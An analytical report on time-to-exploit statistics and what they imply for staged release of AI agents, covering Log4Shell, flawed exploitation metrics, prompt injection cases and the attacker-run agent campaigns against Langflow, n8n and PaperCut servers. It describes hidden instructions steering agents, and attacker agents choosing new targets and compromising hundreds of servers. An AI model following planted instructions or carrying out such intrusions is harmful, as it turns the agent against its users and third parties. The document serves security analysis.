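# How quickly attackers exploit newly deployed AI agent capabilities, and what this implies for staged release

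## What attackers can exploit in a new AI agent, and the dispute over staged release

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, an email account, a code interpreter or a payment account. When a company releases one, attackers can attack the agent itself, usually to target its user, or use the agent to attack somebody else. One response is staged release, which widens access in steps, by user, permission or scale, with a check before each step. The opposite response is to release early, so that real attacks expose the flaws while little is at stake.

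Much of the dispute is about how soon attackers start exploiting a new agent and how soon fixes reach the people who need them. Security researchers have asked the same questions about ordinary software for decades, and their vocabulary is now used for agents too, so it helps to follow one ordinary software flaw from beginning to end.

### The life of one flaw

In July 2013 a volunteer proposed and wrote a new feature for Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record their activity. The maintainers reviewed and accepted it. The feature let Log4j look things up on other servers while writing a log entry, but it had no protection against servers that an attacker controlled. Anyone who could get text of their choice into a log could therefore make the machine fetch and run their code. A flaw like this, which lets someone make a system do what its owner did not authorize, is called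 a vulnerability. Developers later built Log4j into thousands of other packages.

The *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by a US government panel called the Cyber Safety Review Board, gives an almost day-by-day account of how the Log4j flaw, better known as Log4Shell, was disclosed and patched. On November 24, 2021, more than eight years after the flaw was introduced, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported it by email to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j. Apache worked on the fix in public and tagged a near-final version on December 6, without a security warning. On December 9, a Chinese security firm, BoundaryX, disclosed the flaw on the messaging service WeChat, with a partly blacked-out screenshot of a working exploit. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had worked out the flaw from the near-final fix, but could not verify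 this. Apache rushed out the patch on December 10, along with the flaw's CVE number, a public identifier assigned to most known vulnerabilities.

An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. Exploitation in the wild begins when someone uses the vulnerability against real systems without their owners' permission, not when an exploit is published. For Log4Shell, it began very soon after publication. One company saw a spike in scanning for vulnerable machines in less than two hours, and five days later the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 exploitation attempts per second. Some of this activity came from researchers, who were also scanning. Akamai, another internet company, attributed about 57% of the first week's activity to known malicious actors.

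Time-to-exploit is the time from a flaw's disclosure or patch (sources differ) to its first known exploitation, and it is negative if exploitation came first. For Log4Shell, it was roughly zero days from disclosure. It was slightly less than zero from the patch, because Apache received reports of attacks before the fix was out. One company saw somebody use the flaw on December 1, which would make the figure minus eight or minus nine days. However, the company judged the activity consistent with testing of the Alibaba engineer's own demonstration code, and the Board found no other sign of use before disclosure. Attacks that begin before or on the day of disclosure count as zero-day exploitation, and later ones as n-day exploitation. Log4Shell therefore counts as a zero-day whether attackers had a week's head start or learned of the flaw from the public post.

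Log4j remained a problem after the patch. Nobody had a list of the systems that contained it, and by the end of December researchers had reported four more flaws in it, three of which needed further upgrades. A patch adoption curve plots the share of affected systems that have installed a fix against the time since its release, and the Board expected the tail of Log4j's curve to last perhaps a decade or longer. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that about 13% of nearly 300 million Log4j downloads in 2025 still contained the original flaw. This figure counts downloads rather than running systems, so it isn't a point on the curve, but it shows that developers were still downloading vulnerable versions almost four years after safe ones came out.

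Few flaws are dated this well. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, searched open records for the same milestones in 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They could date the disclosure for 98% and a fix for 15.7%. They found no dates for reports to vendors, and the dates when organizations install fixes are not public either. Most of their exploitation dates came from known-exploited catalogs (KEVs), which are dated lists of vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation, kept by government agencies or security firms. These catalogs usually give the date a vulnerability was listed, which can be long after the first attack.

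### What an agent adds to a chatbot

A chatbot takes in text and returns text, whereas an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows from the programmer Simon Willison. In the paper's running example, a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The software around the model sends it the request, the chat history, stored facts such as the user's location, and descriptions of the available tools, all as text. The model outputs a call to a weather service. The software makes the call, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This time the model outputs a call to the spreadsheet tool. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or reaches a limit on steps.

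An attacker can exploit nearly every part of this setup. Because the agent has tools, a bad output can become a harmful action. The agent also holds the passwords and keys to its user's accounts, so whoever steers it can act in those accounts without stealing the credentials first. The forecast is another opening for attack because it is text from a stranger that enters the same input as the user's request. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents, and all four mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way.

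The last addition is action without review. Some developers rely on the user to approve what the agent does, but *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that safeguard. It describes how security researchers at IBM attacked two commercial agent products in 2025, with authorization. The developers of one product, a coding assistant, told the researchers that a user who invoked the assistant was consenting to anything it then did. The researchers found that an attacker could hide instructions from the human reviewer that the assistant could still read. Tests of two products cannot establish how common this problem is, but they show that users may be approving something they cannot see.

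A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can send it input or take data from it. An agent's attack surface includes plenty of ordinary software. For example, Langflow, a tool for building agents, had a flaw that let strangers run code on its server without logging in or fooling a model. MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) marks the exploitation as active and shows that the US government added the flaw to its catalog of exploited flaws on May 5, 2025.

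### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection is the attack specific to language models. An attacker hides instructions in content an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. In a harmless case reported by the Daily Dot, a LinkedIn user named Mattis put a line in his profile asking for a flan recipe. A recruiter's AI tool collected the profile text to write to him, and the recipe appeared in the email. Mattis had edited only his own profile and never accessed the recruiter's system.

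The same trick can do more harm when the agent can do more. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) lists leaked files, arbitrary commands and unauthorized emails among the possible results. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide written with agencies from four other countries, describes an attacker who sends a phishing email to an inbox that an agent monitors, causing the agent to download malware.

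David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. In SQL injection, a much older attack, someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can stop this completely because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including both the user's request and any web page written by a stranger. Developers can reduce the risk by training the model to give less weight to instructions that appear in outside material and by restricting what the agent can do.

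If he is right, the life cycle of Log4Shell applies only partly to agents. A later version of Log4j removed the flaw, but prompt injection may have no complete fix. Developers may only be able to build models that attackers fool less often and limit the damage agents can do when attackers succeed.

### Agent as target, agent as tool

"How quickly attackers exploit new agent capabilities" can mean how soon they attack a new agent, or how soon they use its abilities against people who may never have heard of it, for example to find holes in a company's network. Launch-to-attack time measures the first. It is the time from the release of a product or feature to the first known attack on it.

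The difference matters a good deal for staged release. Mattis needed no account with the recruiter's software, and an attacker who plants instructions on a web page needs no access to the agent either. A small launch limits how many users such an attacker can harm, but it does not keep the attacker out. An attacker who wants to use the agent as a weapon does need access, so a restricted launch can withhold it altogether, provided that the vetting works and nobody else offers an equivalent. A developer can also strengthen its own agent against attacks, but it cannot patch the software of everyone the agent might be used against. Some incidents involve both kinds of attack, as when an attacker hijacks one person's agent and has it send malware to that person's colleagues.

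Neither question covers an agent that does harm with no attacker involved. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on attacks against agents and, separately, on uncompromised models that still threaten security, for instance by completing a task as literally specified but in a way nobody wanted. It excluded the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, which it covers in other guidance. An agent that emails a private file to a stranger may have followed a planted instruction or may have malfunctioned without one, and it can be impossible to tell which without the logs. An incident count that mixes the two is a poor measure of how quickly attackers act.

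### The two arguments

The case for staging, set out as premises, runs as follows.

1. Attackers begin to exploit a new agent, or to use it against others, soon after its release.
2. Fixes spread slowly, so many users stay exposed after a fix exists.
3. New features add openings for attack, including some that nobody has yet examined.
4. Limited access gives defenders time before the attackers arrive, and the defenders use it.
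5. Therefore developers should widen access in steps, with defenders among the first to get it.

The case for early exposure needs fewer steps.

1. Real attacks reveal flaws that tests before release miss.
2. The fixes generalize: they also protect against later attacks and in later, more powerful agents.
3. Early harm is small, because early agents can do little and people trust them with little.
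4. Therefore developers should release early and let the attacks come while they are cheap.

The speed of attackers does not settle the dispute between early exposure and staged release. Early exposure depends on attackers, because developers learn nothing from a release that nobody attacks. The first stage of a staged release is also a kind of exposure, so the two policies differ over who should be able to reach the agent at that point and how much it should be able to do. Governments have so far leaned towards caution. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, a law firm's summary of the guide from the Australian centre and its partners, reports the advice to deploy agents progressively, starting with lower-risk tasks. That advice is for organizations that adopt agents, though, and a company deciding when to sell one faces a different choice.

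Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. The dates of the first attacks show how quickly attackers move, and these should include both attacks against agents and attacks that use them. A researcher's demonstration does not count as an attack, just as a published exploit does not. Patch adoption curves show how slowly fixes spread, at least where users install the software themselves. Where the agent runs on the company's own servers, the relevant evidence is the date the company changed the service. To test whether features give attackers more openings, one could compare the same product with and without the feature, using either the flaws people report or the success rate of test attacks.

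Testing the claim that defenders use their extra time requires records from defender-first access, the form of staged release in which organizations that secure software get a model before the public does. The key figure is the number of flaws fixed before the public release. The number found is weaker evidence, because attackers can still exploit a flaw that hasn't been patched. It also matters whether attackers had to wait for the public release or got an equally good tool in the meantime.

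To support their first premise, proponents of early exposure need examples of flaws that surfaced in real attacks after competent testers had looked for them and failed to find them. For the second, they need evidence of hardening, meaning a lasting fall in the success or harm of attacks rather than the repair of one flaw. Testers can check for this by attacking later versions with both old and new methods. David C presents SQL injection as a warning, though its history could seem to support early exposure. He says that a decade of breaches led to better defaults and that the attack is now rare on websites, but that the breaches were costly and the remedy that worked for databases is not available for language models.

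The size of early harm can be measured by losses, compared with what the agent could do at the time and with the losses the same attack would cause later. These losses should include the work of responding. When the Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2022, it knew of no significant Log4j-based attack on critical infrastructure, yet one US cabinet department had already spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks from the flaw.

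## Time-to-exploit: what the figures measure

Published figures for how soon attackers exploit flaws in ordinary software are hard to reconcile. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, estimates the average for 2025 at minus seven days (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). VulnCheck, which keeps a catalog of flaws known to be exploited, gives a median of 80 days for the first half of 2026 in *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the trend, puts the median for 2025's flaws at zero in its *Methodology*. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median of 298 days in open records, after leaving out bulk catalog listings and flaws with signs of exploitation before disclosure.

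These figures can differ this much without error because they measure different intervals in different sets of flaws. But the case for staged release assumes that attackers move soon, and defenders are in a very different position if exploitation comes at minus seven days than if it comes at 298 days.

### Choosing the start and the end

For a single flaw, time-to-exploit is the time between a start date and an end date. The start date can be when the flaw is disclosed, when its patch is released or when its CVE record is published. The end date can be when an exploit is published, when the first known attack occurs or when the flaw is listed in a catalog.

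Take an invented flaw. The vendor discloses it on March 1, attackers first use it on March 4, and a researcher publishes an exploit on March 6. The patch comes out on March 10, the CVE record on March 12 and the catalog listing on March 20. The nine possible answers, in days, are:

| Clock starts at | Exploit published | First attack | Catalog listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 5 | 3 | 19 |
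| Patch | −4 | −6 | 10 |
| CVE publication | −6 | −8 | 8 |

The attackers behave identically in every cell, yet the answer runs from minus 8 to plus 19.

The choice of starting date also affects the figures for real flaws. Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020), in *Think Fast*, analyzed 60 flaws for Mandiant, all either exploited or given a CVE number between January 2018 and September 2019. Patches arrived about nine days after disclosure on average, so an average time-to-exploit counted from the patch is about nine days lower than one counted from disclosure. Mandiant's averages count from the patch. If the nine-day gap still held in 2025, Mandiant's average of minus seven days for that year would be plus two days counted from disclosure.

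The same choice changes what "zero-day" means. Metrick and colleagues call an attack a zero-day if it comes before the patch. By that rule, the hypothetical flaw is a zero-day, even though attackers first used it three days after the vendor publicly disclosed it.

CVE publication is the easiest starting point to look up, and both VulnCheck and the Zero Day Clock use it, but it can come long after a flaw is disclosed. Jericho (2026), who works on the commercial vulnerability database VulnDB, cites an extreme case in the critique *Zero Day Clock*. CVE-1999-0145 covers a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that became public in 1983. A late CVE record can make an n-day look like a zero-day, as in the bottom row of the table. VulnCheck's report on 2025, *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026), acknowledges in a footnote that not every flaw exploited on the day its CVE is published is a zero-day.

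Some studies end the measurement when an exploit is published, whether or not anyone attacks with it. Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, used this method for 11,079 public exploits and found that they appeared an average of 37 days after the patch, with 14% published before it. Householder and colleagues (2020) looked at 75,807 CVE identifiers and found public exploit code for 3,164. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report that the median time to publication was 2 days and the mean was 91. The mean is much higher because a minority of the exploits took months or years to appear.

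Catalog listings show the same spread. Tenable (2025), a security company, measured the time from disclosure to listing in the catalog of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and found a mean of 50 days and a median of 10. For Tenable's own list, the mean was 42 days and the median 5. A writer could truthfully report any of these four figures as the time attackers need.

### How an average turns negative

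Mandiant's time-to-exploit series is probably the most quoted. SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*, a summary on a research portal, gives the first two averages: 63 days for 2018–19 and 44 for 2020 to early 2021. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives 32 days for 2021–22 and 5 for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports an average of minus one day for 2024 and an estimated minus seven for 2025, and explains that exploitation now begins, on average, before a patch is available.

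That sounds as if installing patches had become pointless. A small example shows why it hasn't. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws, six of them 20 days before the patch and four of them 12 days after it. The average is

(6 × −20 + 4 × 12) / 10 = −7.2 days,

close to Mandiant's figure. Yet for the last four flaws everyone had 12 days to install the patch, and anyone who did was safe.

Now suppose that attackers exploit three of the ten flaws early and seven late, with the same delays as before. The average becomes (3 × −20 + 7 × 12) / 10 = +2.4 days. With these delays, the average is negative whenever more than 37.5% of the flaws are in the early group, so a change in the mix can change the sign of the average even if attackers get no faster or slower at exploiting either group.

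The share of zero-days, flaws exploited before a patch was available, rose in Mandiant's data. It was 58% in the sample that Metrick and colleagues studied. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* puts it at 61% to 62% in the studies before 2023 and at 70% (97 of 138 flaws) in 2023. Help Net Security gives two reasons for the fall in time-to-exploit to five days: this shift and faster exploitation of n-days. CPO Magazine adds that companies may have become better at detecting zero-days, in which case part of the fall would reflect attacks that had always happened but were less often detected.

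The mix of flaws in the sample also changed. The 2018–19 sample included old flaws that attackers had only recently begun to exploit, such as two with CVE numbers from 2010 and 2012 that Mandiant first saw exploited in 2019. The 2023 sample contained only flaws disclosed that year, and Mandiant published the results in October 2024, so the gap between disclosure and exploitation could not have reached two years for any of them. In a sample of 60 flaws, one first attacked nine years after its patch adds about 55 days to the average, unless the analysts discard it as an outlier.

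To tell whether attackers have sped up, it is better to leave out zero-days and count only flaws that already had a patch. The shares of these exploited within a week and within a month were no higher in 2023 than in 2018–19, although CPO Magazine describes the 2023 figures as up on prior years. In 2023, attackers exploited 12% of the 41 such flaws within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. Of the 60 flaws from 2018–19 that Metrick and colleagues analyzed, attackers exploited 42% after the patch, including 12% within the first week and another 15% within the first month. As shares of only the flaws exploited after the patch, that is about 29% within a week and 64% within a month.

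With 25 flaws in one group and 41 in the other, the difference at one month means little, and it certainly isn't evidence that exploitation sped up. Long delays did become rarer. At least a quarter of the flaws from earlier years took more than six months to be exploited, compared with only two flaws from 2023. Part of that decline may be real, and part comes from ending the count in 2024.

### Why recent years look faster

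Cutting off the data before slower exploits have appeared is a much bigger problem for the Zero Day Clock. The site sorts exploited flaws by the year in their CVE number and takes exploitation dates mainly from the catalogs of CISA and VulnCheck. The table below shows its figures as audited on May 11, 2026. The last column, added for this report, shows the longest delay that a flaw published on January 1 of each year could have had by that date.

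| CVE year | Exploited flaws | Median delay (days) | Exploited by publication day | Longest possible delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 19% | 3,052 |
| 2019 | 295 | 485 | 22% | 2,687 |
| 2020 | 359 | 231 | 23% | 2,322 |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 31% | 1,956 |
| 2022 | 450 | 68 | 34% | 1,591 |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 42% | 1,226 |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 48% | 861 |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 | 54% | 495 |
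| 2026 | 44 | 0 | 68% | 130 |

The median delay for 2018 is longer than any delay yet possible for a 2025 flaw. If attackers exploited 2025 flaws at the pace the table shows for 2018, more than half of the cases would still be missing from the data, and all the missing cases would be slow ones.

Time-to-exploit figures for recent years leave out attacks that haven't happened yet, a problem statisticians call right-censoring. Suppose every year produces ten flaws that attackers will eventually exploit, four on the day of publication, two after 100 days and four after 1,000 days. Once all ten attacks have happened, the median is 100 days. An analyst who looks after one year finds only six attacks, with a median of zero. Comparing older years with the newest one would then show the median falling from 100 days to zero, even though attackers had not become faster.

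Cyentia, a firm that analyzes security data, shows the same error with repair times. In its example, the average is about 70 days when it includes only repaired flaws and leaves out those still waiting for repair.

Attackers appear slower to exploit flaws from the early years because few people were recording attacks then. CISA's catalog began in November 2021, so a flaw that attackers used in 2018 may carry a date from 2021 or later. For flaws from before 2022, the Zero Day Clock tries to fill the gap with dates from VulnCheck's database of exploits, which moves the end point from attacks towards exploit publication. New flaws appear to be exploited quickly because the slower attacks on them haven't happened yet, so both errors tilt the trend towards faster exploitation.

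The Zero Day Clock has also changed its definition of time-to-exploit. According to an earlier method page, it measured up to the point when demonstration code appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, and set negative values to zero before taking medians. Jericho found two definitions on the site at once, one ending at confirmed exploitation and the other at an available exploit. Jericho suspects that the chart shows "more of a data skew than anything else", and counts 89 zero-days in VulnDB for 2024 where the Clock had 320. VulnDB is a commercial rival to the Clock's free sources, so Jericho has an interest, but the complaint about dates is correct and easy to check.

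Gerlach (2026) gives the Clock's average for 2026 as minus 23 hours in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, a post on the blog of a company that sells security testing. Gerlach accepts that censoring leaves out slow cases but argues that it cannot explain a negative average, because leaving them out can pull the average towards zero but not below it.

The ten flaws from before show why this is wrong. Three were attacked 20 days before disclosure and seven were attacked 12 days after, so the true average is +2.4 days. If five of the later attacks haven't happened yet, the analyst sees only three early attacks and two late ones, and the average is −7.2 days. Gerlach is right that a negative average requires some attacks before disclosure, but such attacks happen every year.

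The Clock trims the extremes before averaging, but its average can still be negative when attackers exploit most flaws after disclosure. If they exploit 40 flaws 20 days before disclosure and 60 flaws 5 days after, the average after dropping the five most extreme values at each end is −4.7 days. The trimming therefore doesn't justify Gerlach's further inference that attackers must now exploit most flaws before disclosure.

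The standard correction for censoring is to track every flaw for the same length of time, for example by counting how many flaws published in a given half-year were exploited within 31 days. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) does roughly this. Its count for the first half of 2026 was about 200, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. The number of published CVEs rose by 45% in six months, so attackers became less likely to exploit any given new flaw within a month. These counts show nothing like the collapse on the Clock, although the 2026 count may still rise because, as Garrity says, evidence of exploitation often surfaces late.

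### A falling median without faster attacks

VulnCheck's headline figures avoid most of the censoring because they group flaws by when evidence of exploitation first appeared, rather than when the flaw did. A flaw from 2015 with no evidence of exploitation until 2026 counts towards 2026. The median time in these figures from CVE publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, and VulnCheck concludes that exploitation is getting faster.

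The share of flaws exploited on or before publication day moved the other way. It was 23.6% in 2024, 28.96% in 2025 and 23.43% in the first half of 2026. One can see how both things happened from VulnCheck's own counts, with its smallest groups merged here:

| Time from CVE publication to exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
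| 1–31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| 1–2 years | 92 (10.4%) | 56 (11.3%) |
| More than 2 years | 228 (25.8%) | 92 (18.6%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

Attackers had exploited 38.0% of the flaws in the 2025 group within a month of publication and 38.6% of those in the 2026 group, so that share barely changed. But the share of flaws more than two years old (bottom row) fell from over a quarter to less than a fifth.

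Without those old flaws, the trend reverses, with the median in the 1–31 day group for 2025 and the 32–365 day group for 2026. The fall from 120 to 80 days therefore happened because fewer old flaws were newly exploited, and it is not evidence that attackers exploit new flaws sooner.

It is harder to say why there were fewer old flaws. The mix in a catalog depends on who reports to it. VulnCheck added the security company CrowdSec as a source in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 the most frequent first reporter was Patchstack, which specializes in the website software WordPress. Content management systems, the category that includes WordPress, accounted for a third of the 2026 flaws, a larger share than VulnCheck had seen before. A different set of reporters could move the median again next year even if attackers were no faster or slower.

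### What the exploitation dates record

Of the 3,756 exploitation dates that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could use, 2,401 came from catalog listings and only 875 from first-hand observations. Nearly all of those observations came from honeypots, decoy machines that log attempts to break into them.

Catalogs sometimes list flaws in bulk. CISA entered 287 on its catalog's first day, and another catalog added 324 on a single day in 2023 when it imported its history. In all, 1,041 exploitation dates fell on bulk listing or import days, and those dates can be years later than the actual exploitation.

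Other errors make attacks look earlier than they were. In the first version of the study, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates when someone published an exploit, because a program had recorded entries from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploits, as attacks. Correcting this cut the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy then noticed that one catalog had filled in 11% of its listing dates with the time the CVE record appeared. Treating those as real listing dates would have raised the corrected count of early attacks from 69 to 157, most of them early by a fraction of a second. Two such errors could add hundreds of false zero-days, and an ordinary summary table would not have revealed them.

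Bonhomme and Dulaunoy mainly wanted to know how long attackers exploit a flaw before a patch exists. They could use only the 590 flaws with a dated patch, and they set aside 135 of these with bulk dates and 89 whose patch and exploitation evidence fell on the same day in an unknown order. The patch evidence came first for 307 of the remaining 366 flaws. For the other 59, the exploitation evidence came first, by a median of 7.6 days.

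The 7.6 and Mandiant's minus seven measure different things, so their similarity doesn't mean that two independent datasets agree. The 7.6 is a median over only those flaws exploited before the patch, while Mandiant's figure is a mean that also includes flaws exploited afterward. The dates behind the 7.6 are also weak, and the true figure could be higher or lower. For 50 of the 59 flaws, the exploitation date is the date of a catalog listing, which makes the gap look shorter if the listing was late. For 42 of them, the patch date is that of Red Hat, a distributor of Linux software, whose patch may come months after the original developer's fix and so make the gap look longer.

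The 59 cases are 16% of the 366, far below Mandiant's 70% for 2023. This doesn't show that zero-days are rare, because a method that relies on listing dates will miss many early attacks.

Attacks can go unseen for months before a flaw is disclosed. In 2012 Bilge and Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers for attacks that predated the disclosure of the flaw, and found 18 flaws exploited this way. According to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's summary, those attacks had lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, with a range from 19 days to 30 months. Time-to-exploit for zero-days alone was therefore already strongly negative by 2012. Mandiant's figure of minus seven reflects the balance between zero-days and other exploited flaws.

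Bilge and Dumitraş also found that the volume of attacks rose by a factor of as much as 100,000 after disclosure. Time-to-exploit measures only the time to the first attack, which may involve a handful of carefully chosen victims. It doesn't measure when the danger starts for ordinary users, which is often when the flaw becomes public.

### Which claims hold up

The security company Rapid7 (2023) studied 50 of the most notable flaws and attacks of 2022 and reported that attackers had exploited 56% of the flaws within seven days of disclosure, with a median of one day. Rapid7 picked prominent cases, so these figures don't represent the typical delay, but a defender who waits a month to install an important patch is taking a real risk.

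That speed applies to a small minority of flaws. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws in VulnCheck's catalog was 1.4% of the number of CVEs published. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data show evidence of exploitation for 3,690 of the 418,263 CVEs on record, which is under 1%. Every average discussed here leaves out the other 99% or so, for which the time-to-exploit is either very long or infinite. Counting undetected attacks would raise the share, but exploited flaws would still be a small minority unless such attacks were very common.

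Publicity alone doesn't determine which flaws attackers exploit first. Mandiant's 2023 study found no consistent link between the release of an exploit and the timing of attacks, and Help Net Security describes two cases from it. A flaw in a WordPress payment plugin was simple to exploit, and automated attacks began soon after an exploit was released. A flaw in Fortinet network equipment got immediate attention and public exploits, but attackers took much longer to use it, apparently because they had to defeat several layers of protection.

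The claim that attackers are getting faster is much weaker, at least for the years since 2021. Zero-days are the best test, since censoring hardly affects them. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) reports that Google's researchers counted a record 106 exploited zero-days in 2021 and 97 in 2023. Google's threat intelligence group (GTIG) counted 90 in 2025, while the Zero Day Clock's percentages imply a rise from about 150 in 2021 to about 260 in 2025. Google's count, which is flat, covers only what its researchers tracked, but it doesn't depend on when a CVE record appeared.

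The signs of acceleration are better in earlier years. Rapid7's 56% for 2022 was a 12% rise on 2021 and an 87% rise on 2020, which implies about 50% in 2021 and 30% in 2020. The choice of notable flaws may have changed between editions, so the figures only hint at a trend. If they are comparable, most of the acceleration happened between 2020 and 2021.

Even if the Zero Day Clock is accurate, its median time-to-exploit had already dropped from 771 days to 68 for flaws numbered in 2021, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 2022. That is a problem for anyone who uses the Clock to blame AI, as Tom's Hardware does in its headline *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day*. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) argues that AI security agents are undermining an EU law, but accepts that the window "was already closing before agents arrived". It relies on the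 same flawed series, which can't prove either that the window was already closing or that AI was the cause. Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

None of this rules out an effect of AI on exploitation in 2026. VulnCheck's counts stop in June, and AI models that write exploits might at first increase the number of attackers who can use a flaw without making the first attack happen sooner.

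Time-to-exploit has a more basic limitation for a company about to release an agent, because it is measured from the date a flaw is disclosed or patched. For Log4Shell, that was eight years after the flawed code was released. Fast exploitation after disclosure is a reason to get fixes to users quickly, but an average of minus seven days doesn't show whether attackers will find a new product's flaws in its first week.

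## How quickly attackers put AI agents to use

A company about to release a model that can write exploits needs a measure of release-to-misuse time, the interval between the first public release of a capability and the first known criminal use of it against a third party. This differs from launch-to-attack time, which ends when someone attacks the agent itself.

The time to exploitation is the time attackers need to get access to a capability and adapt it until it works on a real target. Most of the harm comes later, when they use it at scale.

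### Access and adaptation

Attackers can use an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to run, as soon as they download it. To use the best closed models, they need an account that stays active, and there is a market for such accounts. The May 11 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes tools that open premium accounts automatically and relay services that pool accounts from several AI companies, so that losing one to a ban barely disrupts access.

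Adaptation is harder because the attacker has to connect the model to tools, get past its refusals and find out what it does reliably. Unit 42 got a rare look at an attacker partway through this work because the attacker's agent had accidentally exposed his or her files to the internet. In a session on May 7, 2026, the agent, which ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, downloaded a public exploit for Langflow, the tool for building agents. It found 84 installations and could not break into any of them. Without further instructions, it then compared ten product families and switched to n8n, a workflow tool with 25,209 exposed systems in China. It sampled about 100 of these and found three that ran vulnerable versions, but failed again because their forms required a login. Working by hand, the same attacker stole data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

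Other attackers can skip much of this work by using a framework someone else built. ARTEX is an open-source agent framework for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's consent). *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports an FBI alert of November 13 warning that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organizations in finance, government, defense, healthcare and other sectors. A Help Net Security headline of November 9 said ARTEX had gone from testing tool to attackers' staple in three months. If those months run from its release, criminals began using it within weeks. Because ARTEX is a framework rather than a model, this short interval shows how fast criminals adopt finished tools, not how fast they master a new model.

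### The PaperCut campaign

The best-documented case of attackers using AI agents at scale began on August 31, 2026. Four days earlier, PaperCut, whose software manages printing for schools and offices, had published an advisory about two flaws in its print servers. GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy systems to observe attackers, reconstructed the events almost minute by minute.

The operator, probably a Russian speaker, set up an empty workspace at 14:44 UTC and downloaded the advisory and the versions of the software from before and after the patch. By 15:54 the system was testing exploits. It then built a small imitation of an office network to practice on, and at 18:39, just under four hours after the start, it broke into a real server in Australia. Gaining full control of the victim's network took until 21:00.

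The mass attack started at 08:30 the next morning. Hundreds of agents got into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end of September 2, they had compromised at least 440 servers at 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the servers were in education, probably because schools are big customers of PaperCut.

The agents ran in Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents, but used a DeepSeek model and no OpenAI models. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, a separate analysis of files recovered from the operation, shows that the AI wrote code and also kept track of finished work, obstacles and next steps from one session to the next.

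Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that attackers had already used the two PaperCut flaws as zero-days in late August. The time-to-exploit was therefore zero or less before this campaign's agents began, and 395 more victims did not change it. The agents began four days after disclosure, but much longer after the capability was released, since another attacker's DeepSeek agent had tried the same sort of work 116 days before. PaperCut's customers needed to know about the zero-days and the four-day gap. For a company planning a staged release, the relevant measure is the time since the capability was released, because staging can only delay attackers who are waiting for a capability.

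### From a patch, or a rumor, to an exploit

Anyone who compares patched code with the old version can see roughly where the flaw was. Turning that into an exploit used to take a skilled person, who had to work out how to trigger the flaw, set up a vulnerable copy of the software, try something, see why it failed and try again. An agent goes through the same steps, but each failed attempt uses only computing time, and the result goes back into the model's input for the next attempt. Several agents can also try different ideas at once.

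Patched flaws suit this process especially well. The flaw is known to exist, the agent has a limited amount of code to read, and success can be tested automatically because a correct exploit works on the old version and fails on the new one. An agent looking for an unknown flaw may be searching code that has none. Riley reports similar reasoning from Google's threat intelligence group, which thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use models on n-days than to look for zero-days.

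The criminals behind the PaperCut campaign were mostly idle for the four days before it, since they needed only four hours to produce a working exploit once they started. Researchers, including some at the security company Huntress, had used language models to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure. An attacker who had started on August 27 might well have had one that evening.

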